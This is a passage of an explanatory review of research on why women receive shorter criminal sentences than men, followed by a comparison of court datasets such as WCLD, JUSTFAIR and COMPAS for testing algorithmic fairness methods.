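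Other evidence on whether prosecutors bring charges supports the same conclusion. *Gender and Prosecutorial Discretion* (2020) matched similar cases in one large urban county and found that prosecutors were more likely to accept charges against men. Starr estimated a gap of 1.5 points for federal arrests. These differences are far too small to produce a 63% gap in sentence length. But all three studies measure only whether a case goes forward, and a prosecutor who charges men and women equally often may still charge men with more serious crimes.

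The reasoning of Gaebler and colleagues also helps to clarify how the 5.7 months in Starr's comparison can be used. Holding the offence level equal is reasonable for a researcher studying only how judges treat the cases in front of them, because most of what shaped that level happened earlier, but not for one studying the combined effect of everything after arrest. However, judges also settle the disputed facts, so they partly determine the offence level themselves. Gaebler and colleagues warn that it is hard to isolate the later stages when the same person makes both the earlier and later decisions.

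Didwania (2022), in *Gender Favoritism among Criminal Prosecutors*, found little difference overall between male and female prosecutors, but both were more lenient toward defendants of their own gender. Because of favouritism in charging, defendants whose prosecutor shared their gender received sentences about 5 months shorter than other defendants, or 8% of the average sentence. Differences in the cases that male and female prosecutors received did not appear to explain this difference.

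Unrecorded differences between men's and women's crimes cannot easily explain this pattern, because they would exist whoever prosecuted the case. The pattern is therefore some of the better evidence that gender itself affects charging decisions. But the comparison detects only favouritism that varies with the prosecutor's gender. If male and female prosecutors favoured women equally, this would widen the gap between men and women but would not increase Didwania's 5-month figure.

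## Judging how much of the gap is unfair

Starr's 63% gap includes every difference that the arrest records miss, whether or not it was a good reason for a shorter sentence. A woman who only drove the car for her boyfriend's drug business should get less time than he does, but another woman might get less time because her judge thinks women don't belong in prison, which is unfair. Both women's records look the same as those of men arrested for the same offence, apart from the shorter sentences.

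Starr tested the explanations that researchers and criminal lawyers usually give for the gap in two ways. She checked whether the gap is wider where an explanation should matter most, such as among single parents if the reason is childcare. She also added an official finding or a *departure* (a sentence outside the guideline range for a recognised reason) to her control variables and measured how much the gap shrank. This table shows the reduction as a share of the gap that arose after arrest.

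| Finding or departure | Non-drug cases | Drug cases |
|---|---|---|
| Role in the offence | 14% | 20% |
| Financial loss | 20% | – |
| Drug quantity, beyond its effect on the mandatory minimum | – | 3% |
| Safety valve | – | 9% |
| Help in prosecuting others | 1% (not significant) | 9% |
| Family ties | 2% | 1% |
| Mental health, abuse or addiction | 2% | 1% |

Starr treats each share as a maximum because she added the factors one at a time and some of them overlap. In non-drug cases, the shares add up to 39% of the gap, which is probably too high and still leaves more than half unexplained. In drug cases, they add up to 43%, on top of the third that mandatory minimums account for.

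A factor can explain part of the gap without justifying it. For example, a prosecutor might have accepted weak evidence that a woman played a minor role in the crime.

### The offence and the woman's part in it

Some of the gap may exist because men commit worse versions of the same crimes. Starr doubts that this explains much, because the percentage gap is similar across types of crime and arresting agencies. Men's crimes would have to be worse in almost all of these groups, which is possible, since men might run bigger frauds and also carry more drugs. She adds that the measured gap could instead be too small if police record women's crimes under milder codes.

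Drug cases allow a closer check when the amount seized is on record. Courts' later findings on drug quantity differed substantially by gender even after Starr controlled for that amount. She infers that the findings depart from the facts in ways that depend on gender. But courts may also count drugs from related deals, and a man caught with the same amount as a woman may have sold more in the months before.

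The safety valve poses a similar problem. Among defendants who seem to qualify for it, women are more likely than men to receive it. But prosecutors largely decide whether a defendant has made the full disclosure it requires, and the data do not record what the defendant told them.

Lawyers also offered Starr a "girlfriend theory", in which women are minor players in crimes that their partners lead. The gap is wider when several people are charged together, as it should be if the theory is right. It is 66% in multi-defendant cases and 51% in single-defendant ones. If the gap in multi-defendant cases had also been 51%, it would have been about 16.6 months instead of 21.4. On this rough calculation, group crime accounts for a little over a fifth of the gap in those cases, in line with the shares for role in the table.

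The theory that women get shorter sentences because they play minor roles in group crimes cannot explain the 51% gap among people charged alone. The data also cannot show whether the women were minor players. Some lawyers told Starr that when a couple is involved, officials may assume that the woman followed the man.

### Children, cooperation and hardship

The gap is 52% among people without children, 59% among married parents and 67% among single parents (although the months in Starr's table give 65%). Childcare therefore probably matters, but it cannot be the main reason, since the gap is above 50% even among people without children.

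Officials seem to make most of this allowance informally. The guidelines permit a departure for family hardship only in extraordinary circumstances, and judges typically hold that being a single parent is not enough. Only 2.4% of the women and 0.8% of the men received this departure.

Among single men with otherwise similar cases, those with children received longer sentences, and among married men, having children made no significant difference. Starr argues that if hardship to children is a legitimate concern, it should count at least a little for men.

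One possible defence of the gap is that judges consider who looks after the defendant's children. In an experiment that Starr cites, judges who read short invented cases were less likely to recommend prison if the defendant looked after a child, but not if the defendant only supported one financially. Many of the single fathers in Starr's data may not have lived with their children, but the data record only the number of dependents, not custody.

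The evidence on cooperation is weaker. Women were slightly more likely than comparable men to receive a reduction for helping to prosecute someone else (20% against 17%) and to plead guilty (97.5% against 96.2%). Their cases also ended about two weeks sooner. Controlling for plea and case length reduced the gap by only about 8%.

Starr also questions the direction of cause and effect. Women received larger charge reductions and more favourable findings of fact, so they may have pleaded guilty because they were offered better deals. If women were simply more willing to cooperate, prosecutors could have offered them less and still got the plea.

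Mental illness, addiction and past abuse are harder to test as explanations for the gap. In surveys, women in prison report more mental illness and abuse than men do, but the sentencing data record such problems only when a judge cites them as grounds for a departure. Those departures are too rare to explain more than 2% of the gap, but the data would not show whether officials quietly gave weight to a woman's history of abuse. Starr could rule out simple poverty more confidently, because controlling for education, county income and the type of defence lawyer left the gap almost unchanged.

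### Risk of reoffending and stereotypes

Women reoffend less often than men on average, so a judge might see less need to imprison them. Starr had no data on reoffending, so she could not test this. Her controls for age and criminal history should capture some, but not necessarily all, of the difference in risk.

Under American law, a judge may conclude from a woman's own history that she is unlikely to reoffend. Giving her a shorter sentence because women in general reoffend less is different. It is *statistical discrimination*, the use of a group's average to judge an individual. Starr reads the U.S. Supreme Court's rulings as forbidding officials to rely on gender stereotypes even when the statistics support them. An accurate belief about risk could therefore explain part of the gap without making that part lawful. The same legal question arises for computer-generated risk scores.

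When other explanations don't account for the gap, people usually suspect leniency based on stereotypes. Researchers call it chivalry or paternalism when officials want to protect women from prison. Starr suggests a subtler version, selective sympathy, in which a hard childhood or bad romantic partner seems a better excuse for a woman than for a man. In psychology experiments, people tend to see men as active and women as passive, which could make officials more likely to blame a woman's circumstances for her crime. Starr considers it plausible that discrimination contributes to the gap, mainly because the gap is so large. This argument infers discrimination from the part of the gap that other explanations don't account for, so its strength depends on how well those explanations were tested.

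### Wilson's argument from culpability

*Sentencing Inequality Versus Sentencing Injustice* (Wilson, 2014) argues that the gap largely reflects real differences in how much blame men and women deserve. Wilson, a law professor and former federal prosecutor, accepts that women receive shorter sentences but places the bias outside the courts. Women have fewer chances to lead in business and universities, and she thinks the same is true in crime. In case after case, she saw a woman play a subordinate part in a crime run by her boyfriend, husband, brother or father.

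In one bank robbery she describes, a husband planned the crime and carried a gun. His wife, who depended on him for money and had a baby at home, reluctantly agreed to act as lookout and destroy the evidence. She burned his costume without knowing that the loaded gun was in a pocket, and neighbours called the police when the bullets exploded. She confessed at once and later testified against him. He received 60 months in prison and she received 18, although she had a minor conviction and he had none.

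The wife's shorter sentence is easy to defend. But if the police arrested both for bank robbery, a comparison based on arrest offences could count most of the 42-month difference as part of the gender gap. This is a weakness in Starr's method. Wilson concludes that researchers should compare people sentenced for the same crime rather than rely on national averages.

Wilson's own examples are mixed. In a fraud at a college, the 70-year-old female president received 12 months of home confinement and the male financial aid director who reported to her received 18. Wilson defends the difference on the grounds that he filed the false claims and tried to leave the country. But he had also agreed to cooperate, and the indictment alleged that the president had pressured him. In a third case involving stolen sports tickets, a female and a male associate athletic director each received 57 months. However,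 Wilson concedes that the sentences of two less senior participants, 46 months for a man and 37 for a woman, raise a valid question about bias.

Starr's paper appeared two years before Wilson's, but it already contains the main points against her. Subordinate roles cannot explain the gap among people charged alone. Courts may also find that women played minor roles because they assume women follow men, and the finding would then be part of the bias. Wilson cites the same results on fact-finding as consistent with her view, and they are, because the records contain what the court found but not what happened. Three cases chosen by one lawyer cannot show which reading is right more often.

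### Men and women convicted together in France

*Gender disparities in criminal justice* (Philippe, 2017) makes the comparison that Wilson recommends, on a much larger scale. It uses all French convictions from 2000 to 2003 for offences carrying up to ten years in prison, about 400,000 a year. France had no plea bargaining at the time, and panels of three judges decided these cases after a trial, so negotiated facts cannot explain a gap in these data.

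Women's prison sentences were 15 days shorter than men's after controlling for the offence (using nearly 1,400 categories), the court, the criminal record and other characteristics. That is about a third of the 44-day average, which includes people who received no prison sentence. The published version, *Gender Disparities in Sentencing* (Philippe, 2020), reports the same gap.

Philippe then identified 2,382 pairs of one man and one woman whom the same court had convicted on the same day of the same group crime. In most pairs, both received the same prison term, usually none. The man's term was longer in 22% of pairs and the woman's in 4%. The average gap within pairs was 38 days in the 2017 draft and 25.6 days in a later summary, the University of Bristol's *Gender Stereotypes See Female Criminals Fare Better in Court*. Both figures are larger than the gap among all offenders.

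The man could still have been the leader more often. The data do not identify leaders, so Philippe looked at pairs in which the woman seemed worse on paper:

| Type of pair | Person with more charges or a longer record got the longer prison term | The other person did |
|---|---|---|
| Same gender, one had more charges | 30% | 11% |
| Man and woman, the woman had more charges | 10% | 25% |
| Same gender, one had a longer record | 30% | 8% |
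| Man and woman, the woman had a longer record | 17% | 14% |

In same-gender pairs, the person with more charges usually fared worse. In mixed pairs where the woman had more charges, the man still usually fared worse. A longer record, however, roughly cancelled women's advantage.

These comparisons use only 136 and 255 mixed pairs, and a woman with more charges may still have been the follower. Even so, the reversal is difficult to explain by role alone. Philippe also left out pairs in which the woman faced a lesser main charge, so leniency in choosing that charge cannot have widened the gap. He notes, however, that shorter sentences for women could have a rational basis if prison were harsher for them or deterred them more.

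### Comparing judges with each other

If the gap depends on who decides the case, differences between men's and women's crimes cannot fully explain it. Philippe compared the same French courts in 2000 and 2003, as judges moved between them. When the share of women among a court's judges rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), the gender gap fell by about 10%, or 1.5 days. The share of women among prosecutors made no difference.

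The French result fits the idea that male judges are more protective of women. It fits poorly with Didwania's finding that American prosecutors were more lenient toward defendants of their own gender. If judges behaved like those prosecutors, more women on the bench would widen the gap instead of narrowing it. The countries and jobs differ, but a general theory of male chivalry does not easily explain both results.

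In *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions*, Cohen and Yang (2017) compared US federal judges by the party of the president who appointed them. They matched about half a million defendants sentenced between 1999 and 2015 to some 1,400 judges. Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random, and Cohen and Yang found no sign that the mix of male and female defendants differed between the two parties' appointees.

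Women received shorter sentences than similar men, and the gap was 1.5 months larger under Republican-appointed judges than under Democratic-appointed judges in the same court. That difference is about 30% of the average gender gap, which implies an average gap of around 5 months, close to the 5.7 months Starr found at equal offence levels. Cohen and Yang attribute the difference to the judges because prosecutors did not charge women differently depending on which party had appointed the judge.

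The result does not show which group of judges was right. It also does not prove that judges reacted to gender itself, since Republican appointees might have given more weight to something more common among women, such as caring for a child.

Butcher and colleagues found that women in the Kansas courts were 5 or 6 percentage points less likely than similar men to go to prison. They also used the courts' random assignment of cases to judges. They could use it to study differences between judges, but not the gender gap itself, because defendants' gender is not randomly assigned.

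Those differences were large. Among 173 judges, being sentenced by one at the 75th percentile of strictness rather than the 25th raised a woman's chance of prison for a non-drug crime by about 8 percentage points. The choice of judge could therefore change a woman's chance of prison by more than the adjusted gap between women and men. The arrival of a strict judge in a district also raised women's imprisonment rate by nearly 10 percentage points in the first year.

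Butcher and colleagues then tested whether some judges favoured women more than others did. A judge who is stricter than a colleague toward men should also be stricter toward women, unless at least one of them treats the genders differently as a matter of taste. These are the adjusted imprisonment rates in one district with four judges:

| Judge | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| A | 22.7% | 9.7% |
| B | 25.6% | 7.4% |
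| C | 26.2% | 17.0% |
| D | 30.4% | 14.6% |

Judge B is stricter than Judge A toward men but more lenient toward women, and Judge D differs from Judge C in the same way. Reversals this small could easily be due to chance. Such reversals were statistically significant in only one of the 30 districts with more than one judge, and chance alone would produce one or two.

Butcher and colleagues conclude there is little evidence of a preference for favouring women, and suggest that social ties or bargaining may explain the gap better. But their test, like Didwania's comparison of prosecutors, cannot detect leniency that everyone shares. Many districts also had too few judges for the test to detect differences between judges reliably.

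### How much the gap varies between jurisdictions

The widest comparison is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of other studies. In *What is the external validity of sentencing research?*, Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith (2025) screened 1,024 articles published since 2000. After removing studies that reused the same records, they had 74 studies with 90 estimates of the gender gap. On average, women's prison sentences were 13% shorter than those of men with similar cases (95% credible interval 9% to 17%).

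The 13% figure is compatible with Starr's much larger one. Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith studied sentence length and left out the decision whether to imprison. When a study had several models, they chose the one with the most legal control variables, and Starr's comparison showed that such controls can remove much of the gap. The 13% is therefore closer to a measure of the gap in the final decision than of the gap from everything after arrest.

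The gap also varies widely between places. Women's sentences were about 45% shorter than men's in Maryland and 20% shorter in England and Wales, but there was almost no gap in Spain, Hong Kong, Arizona or Missouri. Differences between jurisdictions accounted for 45% of the variation in results beyond sampling error. The rest came from differences between studies and between estimates within them, including the offences covered and the control variables chosen. The gap in the United States as a whole did not differ from that in the rest of the world.

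The figure for England and Wales needs particular care because it rests on three studies. Almost all research there covers the Crown Court, which hears the more serious cases. Magistrates' courts impose over 90% of sentences, so a 20% gap in the Crown Court is weak evidence of what happens to the typical defendant.

Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith suggest that the gap disappears where strict rules leave judges little discretion, as in Spain and Hong Kong. They did not test this, and evidence from the US federal courts fits it poorly. Those courts have some of the most detailed sentencing rules anywhere, yet Starr found almost the same percentage gap when the rules were binding as when they no longer were.

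In the meta-analysis, studies that controlled for caring responsibilities found about the same gap as studies that did not. This is evidence against childcare being a major cause of differences in sentence length, though childcare may still affect who goes to prison at all.

### Race and punishment for defying gender norms

Explaining the gap only as leniency toward women leaves out race. Starr found a larger gap among Black defendants (74%) than among all other defendants (51%). Black women's sentences averaged 24 months, compared with 41 months for Black men with comparable cases. Among other defendants, the corresponding averages were 26 months for women and 39 for men.

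Starr found that Black men received longer sentences than comparable white men, while the racial difference among women was not significant and was slightly reversed. Part of the apparent leniency toward women may therefore be particular harshness toward Black men, but only part, because the gender gap among other defendants is still above 50%.

Cohen and Yang found that the Republican appointees who were more lenient toward women were also harsher toward Black defendants, by 1.4 months relative to similar white defendants. In both cases, most of the difference came from judges born in the Midwest or the South.

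Another complication is the theory that courts punish some women for defying expectations of how women should behave. Wilson mentions a few studies in which women were treated more harshly for particularly "unladylike" crimes, but she thinks violence or leadership simply counts against women as it does against men.

If the theory held generally, the gap should shrink for violent crime, but Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith found it about the same as for offences in general. Their estimate for firearms offences points towards longer sentences for women, but it is too imprecise to rule out the usual gap.

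Averages like these can miss harshness toward a few women, which would matter most in death penalty cases. *Cornell study finds gendered language gaps in capital trials* (2026), a local news report, describes a 2026 study in which information scientists and law professors connected with Cornell University compared the records of 137 US murder trials that ended in death sentences. The defendants were 89 men and 48 people whom the courts classified as women. The researchers split the records, which averaged about 450,000 words per case, into 500-word blocks, used software to find recurring themes, and then read selected passages closely. They also compared groups that matched on race, parenthood or the defendant's relationship to the victim.

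Language about gender roles, sexuality and appearance was more common in the women's trials, while drugs, immigration, violence and racial tropes were more prominent in the men's. The researchers argue that prosecutors can use a woman's sexual history, or her failings as a mother or partner, to attack her character even when these have little to do with the crime.

The study does not measure whether such language changed a verdict or sentence, because every defendant had been sentenced to death and there were no trials with a milder outcome to compare. It does show how gender can enter a trial in a way that a dataset of charges and sentences would not record. This could harm a woman even where women receive shorter sentences on average.

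### What court records can establish

An adjusted gap does not measure discrimination. In an invented example, 100 men and 100 women have identical files, but 40 of the women and 5 of the men are the sole carer of a child, which the files do not mention. One judge gives every sole carer 20 months and everyone else 40, without regard to gender. The women average 32 months and the men 39. Another judge knows nothing about the children but feels sorry for 40 of the women and 5 of the men, and gives them 20 months and everyone else 40. Both judges produce the same 7-month gap, and no statistical method could tell them apart using only the files and sentences.

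Recording custody would solve that problem, because researchers could then compare carers with carers. But no amount of data would settle whether the first judge was fair. People who think a child's welfare should affect a sentence will call the 7 months legitimate, while others think only the crime should count.

Researchers can at least calculate how large a hidden difference between men's and women's crimes would have to be to explain the gap. Starr's averages for the women's cases were about 25 months for women and 41 for comparable men. Suppose officials ignore gender, and each arrest offence has a serious version that brings a sentence of 60 months and a minor one that brings 20. To produce the whole gap, 51% of the men but only 13% of the women would have to have committed the serious version. If the sentences are 120 and 10 months instead, the shares are 28% and 14%. Whether such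 differences are believable depends on how much the crimes within one arrest code vary, which differs by offence.

Comparing judges who receive similar cases gives stronger evidence that judges influence the gap, but it can't detect leniency that all the judges share. An experiment can isolate the effect of gender by using invented case files that differ only in the defendant's gender, but the judges know that nobody will go to prison.

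The evidence strongly suggests that gender plays some part in the gap. The gap persists among people charged alone and among people without children, and French men often received longer terms than women who had more charges. But none of these studies can establish what share of the gap is unfair, so a researcher who labels all 63% as bias, or all 13%, is assuming something the data do not support.

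## Choosing a sentencing dataset

Researchers can test a fairness method on sentencing records without first deciding how much of the gender gap is unfair. The records are public, include gender, and contain real decisions with serious consequences. Researchers can also roughly check their results against the known direction of the gap. If courts appear harsher on women in a model of past sentences, the researcher should look for a mistake, or for a control variable, such as the final charge, that has reversed the gap.

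The direction of the gender gap is known for sentences but not for every decision in a case. Sargent and Weber report that in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, 62% of Black men and 49% of Black women received bail without an upfront payment, as did 64% of white men and 53% of white women. Men therefore did better on this outcome, at least before any adjustment.

Researchers also choose datasets partly for convenience. Bao, Zhou and colleagues point out in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) that machine-learning researchers sometimes run a new experiment in less than a week to answer reviewers. Such short deadlines favour any free dataset that has people and demographic labels, whether or not it contains the decision the researchers want to study.

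### The main options

The American datasets cover different parts of a case. Cook County's prosecutors published files on the charges they brought and the results. *WCLD* (Ash, Goel and colleagues, 2023) contains criminal cases from Wisconsin's circuit courts, which are its trial courts. The U.S. Sentencing Commission publishes its coded federal cases, and *JUSTFAIR* (Ciocanel, Topaz and colleagues, 2020) adds the judge's name to many of them. The COMPAS data come from Broward County, Florida, where the news organisation ProPublica obtained the risk scores that a commercial tool gave people after arrest.

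| Dataset | Size | Women | Outcomes | Main controls | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook County files | 975,836 rows on opened prosecutions, 831,582 on their results (2021) | Depends on the offences chosen | Bail, charge reduction, sentence | Offence, charge class, age, race | Arrests that prosecutors did not pursue |
| WCLD | 1,476,967 cases, 2000–2018 | 20% | Sentence in days, probation, reoffending | Offence, charge severity, earlier cases, age, race, codes for judge and county | Dismissed cases, changes to the charge |
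| Sentencing Commission files | 1,265,688 records, fiscal years 2002–2018 | 12% in fiscal year 2025 | Prison, probation, fine | Offence level, criminal history | Anyone not sentenced, the judge's name |
| JUSTFAIR | Nearly 600,000 of the federal records | Depends on the matching | As above | As above, plus the judge | Anyone not sentenced, unmatched records |
| COMPAS | 7,214 people in the most used file | About 22% of rows in a larger file | Risk score, new arrest within two years | Criminal history, age, race | Plea bargaining and sentencing |

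Cook County's files suit research on plea bargaining because they contain both the first charge and the final one. However, each row in the sentencing file represents a charge, not a person, as the Cook County State's Attorney's Office (2022) explains in *Sentencing*. Someone sentenced on five charges counts five times unless the researcher keeps only the main charge, as Sargent and Weber did. Filtering also shrinks the usable data quickly, and Sargent and Weber had 47,668 cases left for their study of charge reductions after selecting drug and theft cases with the outcome they needed.

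The county's files are no longer current. At the end of 2024, the Cook County State's Attorney's Office said it was checking the data and hoped to resume updates within 100 days of the new administration. It has since stopped maintaining the sentencing file and publishes dashboards instead. Anyone who uses the data should keep a copy and record the download date, or others may be unable to repeat the test.

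The federal files have the most detail on the guidelines, but combining them takes work. Each annual file has thousands of columns, and the columns change from year to year. To build JUSTFAIR, Ciocanel and colleagues found 2,384 column names common to all 17 years and kept 163 columns, mostly by dropping those with less than a quarter of values filled in. A gender study may need a column that they dropped, such as one recording a rare ground for a departure. Researchers can recover it from the Commission's files because JUSTFAIR keeps the Commission's record numbers. Unlike Starr's linked records, the federal files have no data from the arrest stage.

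JUSTFAIR is useful for comparing judges, which Cohen and Yang could do only with proprietary data. To identify the judge for each sentencing record, Ciocanel and colleagues looked for a court record with the same district, month, year, prison term, fine and probation term. They accepted a match only if exactly one court record fit and the two records shared a section of the criminal code. They then used the case number to find the judge's initials. The *JUSTFAIR datasheet* gives an error rate of 2%, based on 159 cases checked by hand.

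Fewer than half of the federal records remain after this process, and those that remain are not a random sample. If two people in the same district and month both receive three years of probation and no fine, the method cannot distinguish them and drops both. It therefore drops common sentences more often than unusual ones. Women avoid prison more often than men, so the matching may remove men and women at different rates. Researchers should compare the share of women and the raw gender gap before and after matching, and use the original federal files if they don't need the judge's name.

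### How WCLD's design affects a gender study

Ash and colleagues paid the Wisconsin Supreme Court $12,500 for a year's electronic access to court records. They downloaded about 11 million records from 72 counties, including 2.5 million criminal ones. The finished dataset has 1,476,967 cases. Men are the defendants in 80.4%, which leaves about 289,000 cases with women. Most of the crimes are less serious than those in the federal files. Felonies make up 32% of cases, misdemeanours 43% and criminal traffic offences 25%.

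Wisconsin grades crimes by letter. Ash and colleagues converted the letters into numbers, from 7 for misdemeanour U to 21 for felony A, and kept only the highest number in each case, so a researcher cannot see whether a prosecutor reduced the charge. The ranking of U crimes is also doubtful. U apparently stands for unclassified, and an unclassified crime is not necessarily mild, but Ash and colleagues rank U felonies below all other felonies and U misdemeanours below all other misdemeanours. U crimes make up 36% of the dataset. If men and women commit them at different rates, a wrong rank will distort the adjusted gap.

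Sentence length in WCLD is the number of jail days the judge assigned. If that number is zero, Ash and colleagues use the days assigned in a house of correction, another type of local custody. For several charges on the same date, they use the longest term rather than the sum. If a judge gave a man two consecutive 90-day terms and a woman a single 90-day term, WCLD would record 90 days for each. If men receive consecutive terms more often than women, the measured gap will be too small.

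It is also unclear how the sentence column records time in state prison, where Americans usually serve longer terms. Ash and colleagues mention only jail and houses of correction. But one version of their reoffending label is missing for almost 5% of cases because the sentence exceeded two years, so the column seems to include at least some prison terms. Researchers can check this by seeing whether the column shows very long sentences for the most serious felonies.

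Removing dismissed cases matters more because it can hide a gender gap. In a hypothetical example, prosecutors charge 100 men and 100 women with the same crime. Courts dismiss the cases of 20 men and 40 women and sentence everyone else to 100 days. A dataset like WCLD, which includes only the convicted, shows no gap. If dismissals count as zero days, the men charged average 80 days and the women 60.

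Ash and colleagues linked each defendant's cases by first name, last name and date of birth, and they warn that this fails when somebody changes their name. Women change their surnames at marriage or divorce more often than men do, so the dataset probably misses more of their earlier convictions. Some women with a record then look like first offenders. Judges may have given them longer sentences because of that record, which would make the gap among apparent first offenders look smaller than it is. Missed links between cases also make women's reoffending rate look too low.

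Ash and colleagues offer reoffending within two years of judgment as the label to predict, and sentence length as additional information. Anyone studying the sentencing gap must therefore change the label and remove the reoffending columns from the inputs, because they describe events after the sentence. The main reoffending label is missing for the 8% of cases with sentences above 180 days, because those defendants had too little time in the community. It is missing for 13% of African American defendants and 7% of white defendants. Men receive longer sentences, so their labels are probably missing more often than women's, especially in serious cases.

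The two models that Ash and colleagues trained use sex as a predictor, along with age, type of offence and earlier cases. They can therefore give different scores to a man and a woman with the same record, so a gender study should compare versions with and without sex as a predictor. The paper reports error rates by race but not by sex, so researchers have to calculate the baseline rates for men and women themselves. The better model was 66% accurate overall, compared with about 58% for predicting that nobody reoffends.

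### The COMPAS data and their faults

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores a person's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using a survey of more than 130 questions and administrative data. ProPublica obtained scores for people assessed in 2013 and 2014, added their criminal records, and concluded in 2016 that the tool was biased against African Americans. The company behind the tool disagreed, using other measures. The dispute made the data famous, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) calls them perhaps the most widely used dataset in fairness research.

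Barenstein found a serious error in the file that most researchers use. ProPublica wanted to know who reoffended within two years, and its records ended in March 2016, so it should have left out anyone assessed after 1 April 2014. It removed the people in this group who had not reoffended but kept 998 who had, which raised the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

The error affects only some fairness measures. The 998 extra people all reoffended, so they don't change the false positive rate. But a model that is well calibrated on the faulty file will overstate risk on the corrected one. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) add in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* that the official release contains redundant columns and data leakage, in which the inputs reveal information about the label.

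Researchers still use the data to compare men and women. *Exploring Equality* (2025) includes sex as a protected attribute because both groups have enough data points. There are enough for a rough comparison. If women are about 22% of the 7,214 people, there are roughly 1,600 women in the data and about 480 in a 30% test set. Perhaps 200 of those 480 reoffended, so a true positive rate for women would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

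The 22% comes from *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), which uses a larger COMPAS file with 60,789 observations. This figure assumes that the file codes men as 1. About 41,000 of the rows come from pretrial services, but Barenstein counted only 11,757 pretrial defendants in ProPublica's data, so many people must appear more than once. If the same person is in both the training and the test data, the model may seem more accurate than it is.

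The usual label in COMPAS is a new arrest, not a sentence. It is therefore not a sentencing dataset, and researchers cannot use it to test whether a fairness method reduces a gap in sentences.

### Objections to criminal justice benchmarks

Bao and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using criminal justice data as generic examples for new fairness methods. They focus mainly on pretrial risk assessment data, including COMPAS, and one of their objections is measurement error. Nobody observes all crime, so researchers use new arrests as a proxy for new offences, but arrests also depend on where police patrol and whom they stop. Researchers often use missed court dates as a proxy for fleeing, although people also miss court because of work or transport. The protected attribute can also be wrong, since officers record race inconsistently.

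The same number in an input column can also mean different things for different people. Bao and colleagues quote a former public defender in New Orleans, who said that three past arrests were a bad sign for a white man but revealed little about a Black man, because police there arrested Black men for trivial things all the time. If police are less willing to arrest women, a woman may have offended more than a man with the same number of arrests.

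The objection to the inputs applies in full to sentencing data, but the objection about labels applies only in part, because the recorded sentence correctly states what the court did, even if the person deserved something else.

Bao and colleagues also stress that a judge can ignore a risk score and that each jurisdiction decides what to do with it. In one study they cite, the predicted chance of a new arrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10% to 42% across tools. Equalizing a model's error rates therefore doesn't ensure that the resulting decisions are fair.

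Their last complaint is about missing context. Some researchers have treated a prediction of high risk as the favourable outcome only because the dataset codes it as 1. Others have counted bail as favourable even though many defendants cannot afford to pay it. In a study of gender, either mistake can change the size of the equal opportunity gap.

These objections have not ended the practice. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges them but reports results on COMPAS to allow comparison with earlier work, and presents those results as purely technical. That is reasonable if readers treat them that way, but it also gives other researchers a reason to use the same data. Bao and colleagues worry that papers risk rejection if they omit a familiar benchmark. They suggest well-designed simulations for researchers who only need to show how an algorithm behaves. They do not object to studying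 the records with proper knowledge of the courts.

### Results that change with the sample

A small dataset can give unreliable results even if its records are perfect. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, used the same method to train many models on COMPAS, each on a slightly different random sample of the training data. For some people every model made the same prediction, while for others the models split almost evenly.

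They measured this with *self-consistency*, the probability that two such models agree about a person. If $B_0$ of $B$ models predict 0 and $B_1$ predict 1, the estimate is

$$1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

The measure equals 1 when all 101 models agree. It is about 0.5 when they split 51 to 50, so the prediction depends on which model the researcher trained. With random forest models, about half of the people in the COMPAS test data had values below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had values close to 0.5.

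The fairness results also varied, with individual models having very different error rates for the same groups. Averaged over many models, the false positive rates for white and non-white defendants differed by only about 2 percentage points. An earlier study that Ash and colleagues quote had found a difference of 18 points between Black and white defendants. The two studies grouped people differently, so sampling may not explain the whole discrepancy, but a single trained model is weak evidence that a fairness method works.

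Cooper and colleagues found that most of the common benchmarks they tested were close to fair before anyone applied a fairness method. One of the two exceptions was the comparison of men and women in an older census dataset used to predict income. Averaging reduced the gender difference in false negative rates from 6.3 points to 4.1, so researchers can't assume that accounting for sampling will remove a gender gap. They should train the model repeatedly on resampled data, with and without the fairness method, and report the spread of results.

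### What larger datasets repair

Ash and colleagues built WCLD partly in reply to such criticism, and its size makes estimates more stable. The false positive rate has a margin of error of about 0.5 percentage points for African American defendants (333,036 cases) and 1.5 points for Asian defendants (13,540 cases). Women account for nearly as many cases as African American defendants, so the figures for women as a whole should be similarly precise. Asian women account for only about 1,700 cases, which is too few for detailed comparisons.

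WCLD also covers many courts and years, and its documentation lists what its creators removed, which addresses part of the complaint about missing context. However, researchers have to choose which of those years to include. In a companion study that Ash and colleagues summarise on a poster, the racial difference in false positive rates fell from 8% with the oldest data to under 2% with the newest. The study did not test gender, but its result is a good reason to check whether a gender gap also changes with the years selected.

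Findings may not carry over from one dataset to another. In the companion study, adding neighbourhood information made the models fairer between races, but the researchers note that an earlier study of COMPAS found the opposite.

Adding more cases cannot correct biased labels or supply data from a missing stage of the criminal process. WCLD would contain no dismissed cases even if it had ten million convictions, so researchers would only measure the wrong gap more precisely. Ash and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the records are difficult or impossible to remove, and that convictions do not faithfully represent crime.

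Recent datasets involve similar compromises. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) uses Maryland records that include sex and cover more than 4.4 million District Court cases and 700,000 Circuit Court cases. But the data licence prevents the release of the cleaned version, so other teams can't easily use it as a benchmark. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia. Specialists in sentence enforcement checked samples of the reoffending labels and explained the errors, and the team revised its labelling rules until the labels matched the specialists' own. Bao and colleagues recommend this kind of collaboration, but everyone in the data had been to prison, so the dataset cannot show who avoided prison.

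Sentencing data are harder to obtain in much of Europe. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, found that several countries either make verdicts difficult to get or remove the personal details needed to compare groups. Norway is an exception, and its national broadcaster built a dataset of cases, defendants and judges. Chinese court judgments are another large source, which researchers use mainly to test language models.

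### Checks before use

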